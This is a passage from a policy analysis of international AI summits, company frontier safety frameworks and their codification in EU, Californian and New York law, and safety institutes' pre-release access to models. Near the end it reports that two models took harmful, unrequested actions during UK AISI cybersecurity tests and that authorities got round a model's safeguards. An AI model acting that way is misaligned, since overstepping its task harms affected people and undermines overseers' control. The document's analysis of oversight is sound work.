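The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another suggestion was to presume some models dangerous until their developers proved them safe. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits. Their inclusion in the official record is hard to reconcile with the view that the summit only repeated what companies wanted, although postponing them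 placed no burden on the companies.

### The open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) set out its contents for Connected by Data, a British campaign for public control over data and AI, which had coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

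They objected to both the guest list and the theme. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and had concentrated on remote risks from "systems built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for people who lose a job because of an algorithm, or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan. Computer Weekly reported that Sunak defended the theme by saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be very serious if they came about.

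The attendee list partly supports the complaint. It includes none of the three organisations that coordinated the letter, but it does include two that backed it, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla. The critics who attended seem to have had some effect. The chair's summary reports that participants wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same energy as frontier risks, and it mentions bias, inequality and disinformation. Jeni Tennison, who heads Connected by Data, wrote in the Deccan Herald in 2026 that civil society's influence was visible in that summary. She also thought Bletchley was the closest any summit had come to concrete government commitments that put real requirements on technology companies.

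This concession is notable because she helped organise the letter, though she still called the event exclusive. She quoted a statement by civil society participants who feared that treating a narrow section of industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further. By contrast, Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough. The result is mixed on the test for agendas and guest lists. Critics of the theme got present harms into the record, but they didn't change the agenda or the list of parties to the testing plan.

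### Seoul kept the same circle

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in May 2024 and kept the Bletchley format. Velasco and colleagues report that the ministers' session had the same 28 invited participants, 27 countries and the EU. National leaders met separately by video link, in the same group as on Bletchley's second day: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Most of the world's governments, including China's, had no part in the leaders' talks.

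The hosts dropped "safety" from the title and added the opportunities of advanced AI to the agenda. The main result was still a set of safety pledges, signed by companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including at least one from China. The UK's role as co-host probably did much to keep the focus on safety, since the next two summits, which it did not co-host, went in a different direction.

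### Paris turned to investment

France widened the agenda and guest list for its February 2025 summit. The organisers added tracks on topics such as innovation and culture, and the future of work. They expected more than 90 countries to attend, and over 1,000 people took part. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) note in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that a steering committee and working groups included people from outside government. They judge that the groups' influence varied, and say that the French organisers restricted access to the main summit.

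Tennison says France genuinely tried to gather views from around the world, but thinks the wish to promote French innovation and attract investment drove the agenda in the end. The main public-interest announcement was a fund of €400 million over five years. She calculates that this is less than 0.05% of the more than $200 billion invested in AI in 2025.

The US and the UK, which founded the first AI safety institutes, refused to sign the declaration. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) connect the mood in Paris with President Trump's push for deregulation in his first 100 days. But the refusal is weak evidence of industry influence, because the declaration was not binding and signing it would have imposed no duties on companies.

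At least one leading AI company complained that the Paris summit had neglected safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about the risks. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites his forecast that AI could outperform all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks as early as 2026, and "almost certainly" by 2030. *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, blamed President Macron for dropping the safety focus.

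### New Delhi opened the doors, except on the big day

The Indian government recorded 600,000 participants at its summit in February 2026, and for the first time people could attend without an invitation. Tennison, who was there, says organisers brought in students to raise the numbers. Before the event, the lead organiser, Abhishek Singh, told Transformer that the summit's three goals were to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as the world's supplier of AI services, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms.

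Seven working groups covered almost every subject connected with AI. Brazil and Japan jointly chaired the one on safety, which planned to produce a shared collection of tools for testing models and reducing bias, and a global governance framework with few published details. Singh argued that the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park" because the worst fears had not come true in the previous two years. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that such a wide agenda would dilute the work started at Bletchley.

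Chief executives had the most prominent places. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei appeared on stage with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and the summit's best-known photograph shows Modi holding hands with a line of mostly American technology chiefs. Nadesalingam reports in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that Modi also held a separate roundtable with chief executives but none with universities. He puts attendance at about 150 academics and many hundreds of people from industry. He gives no source for these figures, and is himself an academic arguing for a larger academic role.

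The complaint about access is better documented. Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers did not let civil society groups attend on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Alanoca and Okolo report the same exclusion, and add that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan and that the summit's only all-women panel got the last session of the last day, in a distant room. On that panel, the journalist Karen Hao warned that companies were taking control of words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". Altman, for example, says he supports regulation, but in her view he means voluntary standards.

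The exclusions are not enough to establish corporate capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. They show whom the Indian government wanted beside its prime minister, but not that any company asked it to keep others out, or that the agenda would have been different if civil society had been in the room. India also asked the companies to share data with governments on how people use their models, so that governments could plan retraining for workers. Shortly before the summit, Singh described getting the companies to agree as a "work in progress".

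Supporters see gains for poorer countries. The declaration, signed by more than 90 countries including the US and China, covers access to AI resources, locally useful innovation and national control over technology. Hickok and colleagues welcome this emphasis and say that Indian organisers brought many more researchers and campaigners from developing countries into the official programme. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not included enough expertise from such countries. She and several partners planned to launch an AI safety research network at the summit to help change that.

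These gains depend on voluntary promises, and the declaration has no system for checking whether anyone keeps them. Hickok and colleagues argue that it says too little about human rights, and they warn that countries could end up renting American companies' models in the name of sovereignty. Those companies would then gain new customers from an agenda designed for the poor.

### Which companies gained

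OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic benefited most obviously from Bletchley, because the summit put their stated concerns at the centre of international policy and gave them seats beside national leaders. They also accepted outside tests of their next models. Companies that sell software for hiring, lending or policing benefited too, probably without having to ask, because the agenda left out most of their products.

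The Paris and New Delhi summits suited a different set of companies. A summit that works as a trade fair helps firms that want investors, government customers or sites for data centres, and both hosts wanted their own countries' firms to benefit. Anthropic did not get the emphasis on safety it wanted at Paris, but its chief executive appeared on stage again in New Delhi. Large AI developers could gain sales from the later summits and were asked to do less on safety, so a company may regret the change in focus and still profit from it.

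National interest explains the summits' agendas better than control by AI companies as a group. The theme changed considerably with each host, and a leading developer publicly objected to the change. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted both business and a voice for developing countries. Companies may still have influenced individual hosts. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 and still had access to the prime minister after the governing party changed. According to the New Statesman, he was the guest at the November 2024 cabinet meeting where Keir Starmer's ministers agreed their commitment to AI.

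### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley participants also commissioned a scientific report, now called the International AI Safety Report, and gave companies much less of a role in it. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group. Under the plan in the UK chair's summary, leading academics would write the report with him and a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them, but companies had no place in either group.

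Sunak said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea for the AI report. But governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas country representatives only advise on the AI report. Bengio and the other writers therefore control its wording, which protects it from governments as well as from companies.

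The arrangement can't protect the choice of subject from government influence, because the British government picked Bengio as chair and asked for a report on frontier AI. The writers therefore began with the same priorities as the summit. Bengio was also an adviser to the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, though he has long worried about advanced AI himself and signed the 2023 letter on extinction risk. His involvement suggests that the Bletchley agenda reflected a real scientific concern, but scientists disagree about whether that concern deserved priority over present harms, and his involvement doesn't show that it did.

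### Proposals for fixed rules, and the plans for Geneva

Velasco and colleagues want to take some of these decisions away from the host. They propose splitting the summits into two tracks:

- The first would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries that meet published criteria, such as having leading AI developers or established rules for AI. The report suggests 15 countries, among them China, India and the United Arab Emirates, plus the EU. Leading AI companies would take part as well, as observers if only governments can be members.
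- The second would deal with AI in the public interest and be open to a wider range of countries and voices. The host would set its agenda.

A committee of first-track members would set that track's agenda and keep a multi-year plan. The previous, current and next hosts would work together, and countries would bid two years ahead to host. A small permanent staff would keep records from one summit to the next.

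Published criteria would make it harder for a host to favour its friends, and a plan made years ahead would be harder for one company to change with a well-timed meeting. But the proposal would also make the format of Bletchley's second day permanent. Companies would take part in the talks on how to govern them, while most civil society groups would be in the other track. The report lists capture by specific interests among the risks of a steering committee. Two of its 30 authors, including a main co-author, work at Google DeepMind, although not every author supports every recommendation.

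Velasco defended the smaller group to Transformer by asking why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that is far behind in AI. Hickok and colleagues instead propose sessions that mix governments, companies and civil society. They also want civil society to help set the agenda, because being invited to speak on a panel gives a group no say in the outcome. They are more critical of the current improvised system too. Without a clear process for choosing hosts or an agenda covering several years, they argue, civil society groups can only react to each summit and struggle to plan or pay for longer involvement. Velasco and colleagues think the flexible format has worked well so far, and want more structure mainly for continuity.

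For the Geneva summit in 2027, Alanoca and Okolo ask the Swiss hosts to include civil society in designing the agenda, choose dates that don't exclude people, and help with visas and travel costs, since the city is very expensive. Tennison hopes that Switzerland's neutrality and tradition of direct democracy will give the public more of a voice. Geneva already hosts AI for Good, a yearly UN-linked event where almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies. As of April 2026, the United Arab Emirates had announced that it would co-host the 2027 summit and host the 2028 summit, but nobody had confirmed either plan.

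## How company safety policies became summit pledges and then law

The summit declarations are not binding, but companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and EU, Californian and New York law now contain similar requirements. Anthropic had published the first such framework eight months before the summit. Critics can therefore argue that an AI company drafted the template for its own regulation, and defenders can answer that legislators added penalties to a voluntary promise.

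### From a company policy to a pledge

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of company safety policies in 2023. It says the first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed that September.

The policy is a set of if-then rules. Anthropic describes a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and strengthens its protections if a model reaches the threshold. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs better security against theft and stricter safeguards against misuse. The version in force in 2025 also set conditions for halting development or release if Anthropic couldn't put these protections in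 place.

Before the Bletchley summit the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At Seoul it got a more specific promise. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gave each company until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a framework for severe risks. The companies also promised to:

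- assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
- in the extreme, not develop or release a model at all if no safeguard could do this.

The last promise is strong, but each company decides when it applies. Under the text, companies should seek "input from trusted actors" on the thresholds, including home governments "as appropriate". They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models and check that they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that it involves no outsiders.

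In a separate statement at Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government. Such thresholds could have taken the central decision away from the companies.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after Seoul, which brought the signatories to 20. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Its count in December 2025 was still 12:

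| Status in December 2025 | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower published | 2 | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Nothing published | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

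Ten of the original 16 signatories had therefore kept their promise. The deadline probably helped. The International AI Safety Report found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), so fewer than six had one when the year began. Most of the rest published within weeks of the Paris summit. The pledge had much less effect on the companies that missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published nothing, and none of them faced a penalty.

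Some frameworks lack elements the pledge asked for. METR found thresholds based on capabilities in nine of the 12, though the Seoul text also allowed other kinds of threshold. Eight set conditions for halting development, but those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not, even though the companies had promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't contain.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the 12 documents more strictly, scoring each against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% just by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The low scores partly reflect the comparison with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their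 methods. But the wording of the frameworks is a problem by any standard. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and it's often unclear who has the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Companies can also change what they promised. By December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all revised their frameworks. Anthropic has done so most often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including complete new editions in October 2024 and February 2026 and at least three smaller revisions after that. A new version may be stricter than the old one, and it is reasonable to replace a policy that no longer suits a company's models. However, Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear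 justification. Some companies also measure their risks against what competitors' models already do. If one of them lowers its standard, the others can follow and still comply with their own frameworks.

### The White House pledges

An earlier set of promises has a longer record. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on red-teaming, security and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

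*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that use the text's own words, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

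The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies averaged about 17% on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements giving CAISI access to their models.

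These scores measure disclosure, which isn't quite the same as compliance. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, though it may have good security reasons for not doing so. Some of the high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no image or audio models got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies had changed anything because of the pledge. For example, every company reports what its models can do, but companies have a marketing reason to do that even without a pledge.

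The records of the White House and Seoul commitments suggest that most companies deliver when a pledge names a document and a date, and that vague pledges are hard to check. Neither set of commitments gave a public body the job of checking compliance.

### From pledge to law

The EU had already passed its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter requires a safety framework. Following the Code is optional, but companies must meet the Act's requirements either way, and the Commission may still find that a company has broken the Act even if it follows the Code.

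The Commission appointed independent experts, rather than companies, to draft the Code. They included Yoshua Bengio and a vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation that had discussed licences. The experts took comments from companies, civil society and other experts over nine months. The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls took effect a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

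California took up the idea next. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, follows that advice. A California State Assembly analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and obey a framework for their frontier models, defined by the computing power used in training. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

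The law's opening findings acknowledge that the idea came from industry. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) notes that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice". The findings justify mandatory reporting on the grounds that not all of these developers report enough to protect the public.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace it entirely with California's text (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators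 agreed to amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) reuses much of California's wording, including the finding about industry best practice.

### Who sets the threshold, and who checks it

The most important clause in any framework is the one that fixes how dangerous a model can become before the company must act. The company writes that clause in all five documents, but the checks on it differ:

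| Document | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company, with government input "as appropriate" | The company, and outsiders if it invites them | None |
| EU Code, July 2025 | The company, which must justify its choice | The EU AI Office, plus outside evaluators with some exceptions | Enforcement under the AI Act, including recall of a model |
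| SB 53, September 2025 | The company | California's attorney general, who can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | The company | A new state office and New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" several subjects, including "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". New York copied that clause almost exactly, but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law specifies where a threshold should lie, so a company could decide that its model needs stronger safeguards once the model helps a novice to make a weapon, or only once it helps an expert. The California law's list of violations includes breaking one's own framework, but not setting a threshold too high.

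The EU Code is stricter. A company must set measurable risk levels, including at least one higher than any its model has reached, so it has to decide in advance how to handle a more dangerous model. It must add a safety margin and can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgement, but it must send the AI Office its detailed reasons before putting the model on the market. It must also give the office its full framework within five business days of approving it, whereas the two American laws let companies remove trade secrets from what they publish.

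Governments took over several other decisions. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- large cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers.

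A company can no longer leave one of them out just because its own framework never mentioned it. All three sets of rules also require companies to explain changes to their frameworks, which addresses one of the faults Stelling and colleagues found. The American laws forbid false statements about compliance and require companies to report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

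Independent audits were the main requirement dropped in both states. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. The final RAISE Act also omits audits that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState. Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, which is close to what they had accepted at Seoul. New York did give its new office, which the developers fund, the power to make rules, including further reporting requirements, without a new statute.

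Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to use vague terms like "as appropriate", because a precise promise creates evidence for a future lawsuit. Stelling and colleagues note that it's still legally unclear what would count as a violation of a framework in California. The law also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

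### Edelman's theory

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process by which organisations shape the meaning of the laws that are supposed to control them. She developed the idea by studying laws against discrimination, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman extended it to privacy law (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024).

The process begins with a vague law that prescribes procedures more than results. Companies' lawyers and compliance staff have to work out what compliance means, and they do so in ways that protect their employer. They write policies, appoint officers and set up complaint procedures. Regulators with no clearer standard start to treat these measures as evidence of compliance, and may eventually accept them as compliance in themselves. A company can then satisfy the law with a good policy document without changing its conduct.

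In Edelman's theory the law comes first and companies then interpret it, but Anthropic wrote its safety policy two years before California required one. Companies therefore influenced the text of the law as well as its interpretation. The later stages could still follow her pattern. Both American laws mostly prescribe a document and a process, and they require companies to describe how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices". The EU Code defines a best practice as one "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models, which lets the companies jointly set the standard. But it also requires each framework to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

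Two features of the new laws count against Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity. In her theory, compliance structures protect a company because nobody tests them against its behaviour, but California and New York can fine a company that departs from its own framework. In the EU, the AI Office can examine a company's reasons and disagree with them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* concluded that AI policy was clearly subject to legal endogeneity, but it came out a year before SB 53 became law. The theory will fit the EU well if the AI Office routinely accepts frameworks that are complete on paper but too weak in substance. In California it may fit even if officials are diligent, because the law gives them little power to reject a company's threshold.

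### Whose template?

The critics have good evidence that the idea came from companies. Companies had frameworks before any government required them, and two state legislatures cited that practice as the starting point for their laws. *Law Proofing the Future* criticised technology firms' use of the term "best practices", which now appears in statute. Developers have kept control of the threshold, the clause that matters most to them, throughout. Starting from the companies' documents may also have narrowed the debate, since legislators asked how to make frameworks more reliable rather than, for instance, whether a company should need a licence.

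But the companies had a smaller role than the word "template" suggests. METR, which came up with the idea, isn't an AI developer, although it offers companies help with their frameworks. Advocacy groups sponsored the California bill, and the EU's drafters were independent experts. The laws also don't look like the barriers to small rivals that Stigler's theory would predict. The main duties in California and New York fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's drafters wrote in a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to be covered.

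Defenders also point out that legislators added requirements no company had offered at Seoul, such as fines for breaking a framework and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The companies had agreed to share unpublished information with their home governments, but only "as appropriate", whereas those that follow the EU Code must send the AI Office their full frameworks and their reasons for releasing a model. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that the Code would probably make companies' practices safer by turning general duties into concrete standards. The voluntary stage may have made legislating easier. Once a dozen companies had published frameworks, none could plausibly tell a legislature that writing one was impossible, and officials could see from the weak ones what a law needed to fix.

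On the test for pledges, the charge is therefore half right, because officials adopted the companies' existing practice as the pledge but later laws added to it. They add most on disclosure and least on how much risk is acceptable. The Code and the two state laws still let each company choose its own risk thresholds, and none contains the shared thresholds that 27 governments agreed at Seoul to develop. This may be because companies resisted shared thresholds, or because nobody yet knows how to set them well.

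## How institutes get access to models, and who can refuse it

The EU, Californian and New York rules all let a company decide how dangerous its own models may become. An AI safety institute can check that judgement before a launch only if it can test the model, and in the UK and the US the company decides whether to allow that. In September 2026 Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to UK AISI first. The White House also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

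### How a model reaches an institute

The details vary, but a pre-deployment test usually goes like this:

1. The company and the institute sign a voluntary agreement, often a memorandum of understanding.
2. As a launch approaches, the company decides when to share the model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the US government 30 days before wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.
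3. The company opens an interface through which the testers can send the model tasks, or supplies a special version with weaker safeguards. An ordinary version may refuse a question about weapons, and the refusal hides what the model knows.
4. The institute runs its tests in the time left before the launch.
5. The institute tells the company what it found. The company chooses what to fix and whether to go ahead.

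A company can limit access without refusing it. It might hand over the model only two days before launch, or offer only the version that customers will get. Either way, it could truthfully announce that a government had tested its model, so the terms of access matter almost as much as whether a company grants it.

### What the agreements contain

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the older partnerships as "ongoing", with updated memoranda. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test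 AI models* reported that Anthropic stayed in the scheme even though the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk in March.

The May announcement, which officials later deleted, outlines the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release and do other research on them. Companies "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other government agencies may take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had still not released.

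But CAISI didn't announce how long before a launch it receives a model or how long it may keep testing. It also didn't disclose whether a company can comment on a finding beforehand or block its publication, or what happens if one side breaks the agreement. The announcement calls any changes that companies make after a test "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI apparently can't require them.

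The British terms are vaguer still. In June 2023, before UK AISI existed, Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what the companies had promised to share, and warned that, with no legal framework in place, they could influence how the government approached the safety of their own products. Three years later UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to MPs about "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as saying in the same letter that "trusted relationships" let the institute test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", so he evidently didn't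 expect it to test every new model.

This vagueness makes companies harder to hold to account. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken a promise or done something the agreement allowed.

### The bargaining problem

Suppose an institute finds something embarrassing in a model shortly before its launch. If it publishes the finding, the public and other developers learn something useful, but the company may be slower to hand over its next model. An institute that weighs these two effects will hold back whenever

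benefit of publishing < (increase in the chance of losing access) × (value of future access)

The right-hand side is large for a body with few suppliers and no legal powers. It would fall to zero if the company had no choice about access. It also shrinks if the institute has other suppliers, or if bad publicity from refusing would hurt the company badly.

The company gets expert advice and a public statement that a government has tested its model. In September 2026, for example, when ITPro asked about Anthropic's refusal, a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered that UK AISI had just tested "OpenAI's most powerful model GPT-6 Astra before public release". The spokesperson gave no result, but a customer could easily take the statement as praise for the model.

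If the two sides follow these incentives, several kinds of behaviour should appear:

- The institute thanks companies in public and avoids criticising one that refuses.
- It publishes bad results late or vaguely, or leaves out the company's name.
- It accepts short testing periods and limited versions without complaint.
- Companies offer a model when they expect useful advice or good publicity, and hold it back when a test might delay a launch.

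An institute may suppress a finding without any threat or private bargain, because an official who wants to test the next model can see that publishing it might put access at risk. This is hard to detect from outside, since an institute that has suppressed a finding looks the same as one that had nothing to report.

### Early difficulties in Britain

In 2024, within months of the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that UK AISI had been unable to get access to some models before release. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by the reports.

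The committee wanted to use publicity as a substitute for legal power. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov in May 2024, its chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for pre-deployment testing. He also wanted the government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators needed more powers. Being named would have damaged the reputation of a company that refused. But an institute that has to name the companies that supply its models risks annoying them, so the proposal would have worked better if someone else had named them.

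Clark said Bletchley had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. This was a generous reading of the companies' promise to support testing, which set no deadline and did not specify any models. A company could therefore withhold a model and still say it supported independent testing.

Access had improved by 2026. In June a minister told the Lords that UK AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" to get Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another speaker in the debate complained that President Trump had given Anthropic so little time to act on a new American restriction.

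That restriction was an export control. The US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models after American authorities found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. In August, according to the Financial Times, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain. Officials were therefore already worried when Anthropic launched its next Mythos model.

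### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and offered it only to approved American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible", but it didn't explain why UK AISI had to wait.

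De Zoete confirmed the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as saying that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that UK AISI was in daily contact with the company and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter fits the first prediction of the bargaining problem well, because de Zoete told MPs the facts but, in the passages that ITPro and Mint quote, didn't criticise Anthropic or ask for the power to compel it.

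De Zoete's account differs slightly from the headlines. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, while de Zoete described UK AISI as one of many organisations that lacked access because they were foreign.

Anthropic may have left UK AISI out in retaliation for bad publicity, but US export policy explains the facts better. In early August, four weeks before Anthropic's decision, the institute had disclosed that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took harmful, unrequested actions during its cybersecurity tests. If Anthropic was retaliating, this would be strong evidence that testers can lose access for reporting unfavourable results. But OpenAI had received the same kind of publicity and still gave UK AISI its next flagship model. Anthropic's restriction also covered every organisation outside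 the US, including those that had never published anything about its models.

UK AISI's own conduct also counts against the prediction that it would keep quiet. It named both companies' models in August. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), its detailed study of the Mythos 5 incident, says that the problems were particularly prominent in that model. UK AISI published the study on 23 October, less than two months after Anthropic had shown that it could leave the institute out. The institute may have kept back other unflattering findings, and an incident involving real people outside the test would have been hard to hide, but it did not behave as though it was afraid of Anthropic.

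Critics such as Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew a more general lesson from the episode. He wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent tests mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* also raised the possibility that Anthropic had made a single decision about one model, and suggested that the next launch would show which view was right. The White House intervened before that could be tested.

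### What Washington asked for

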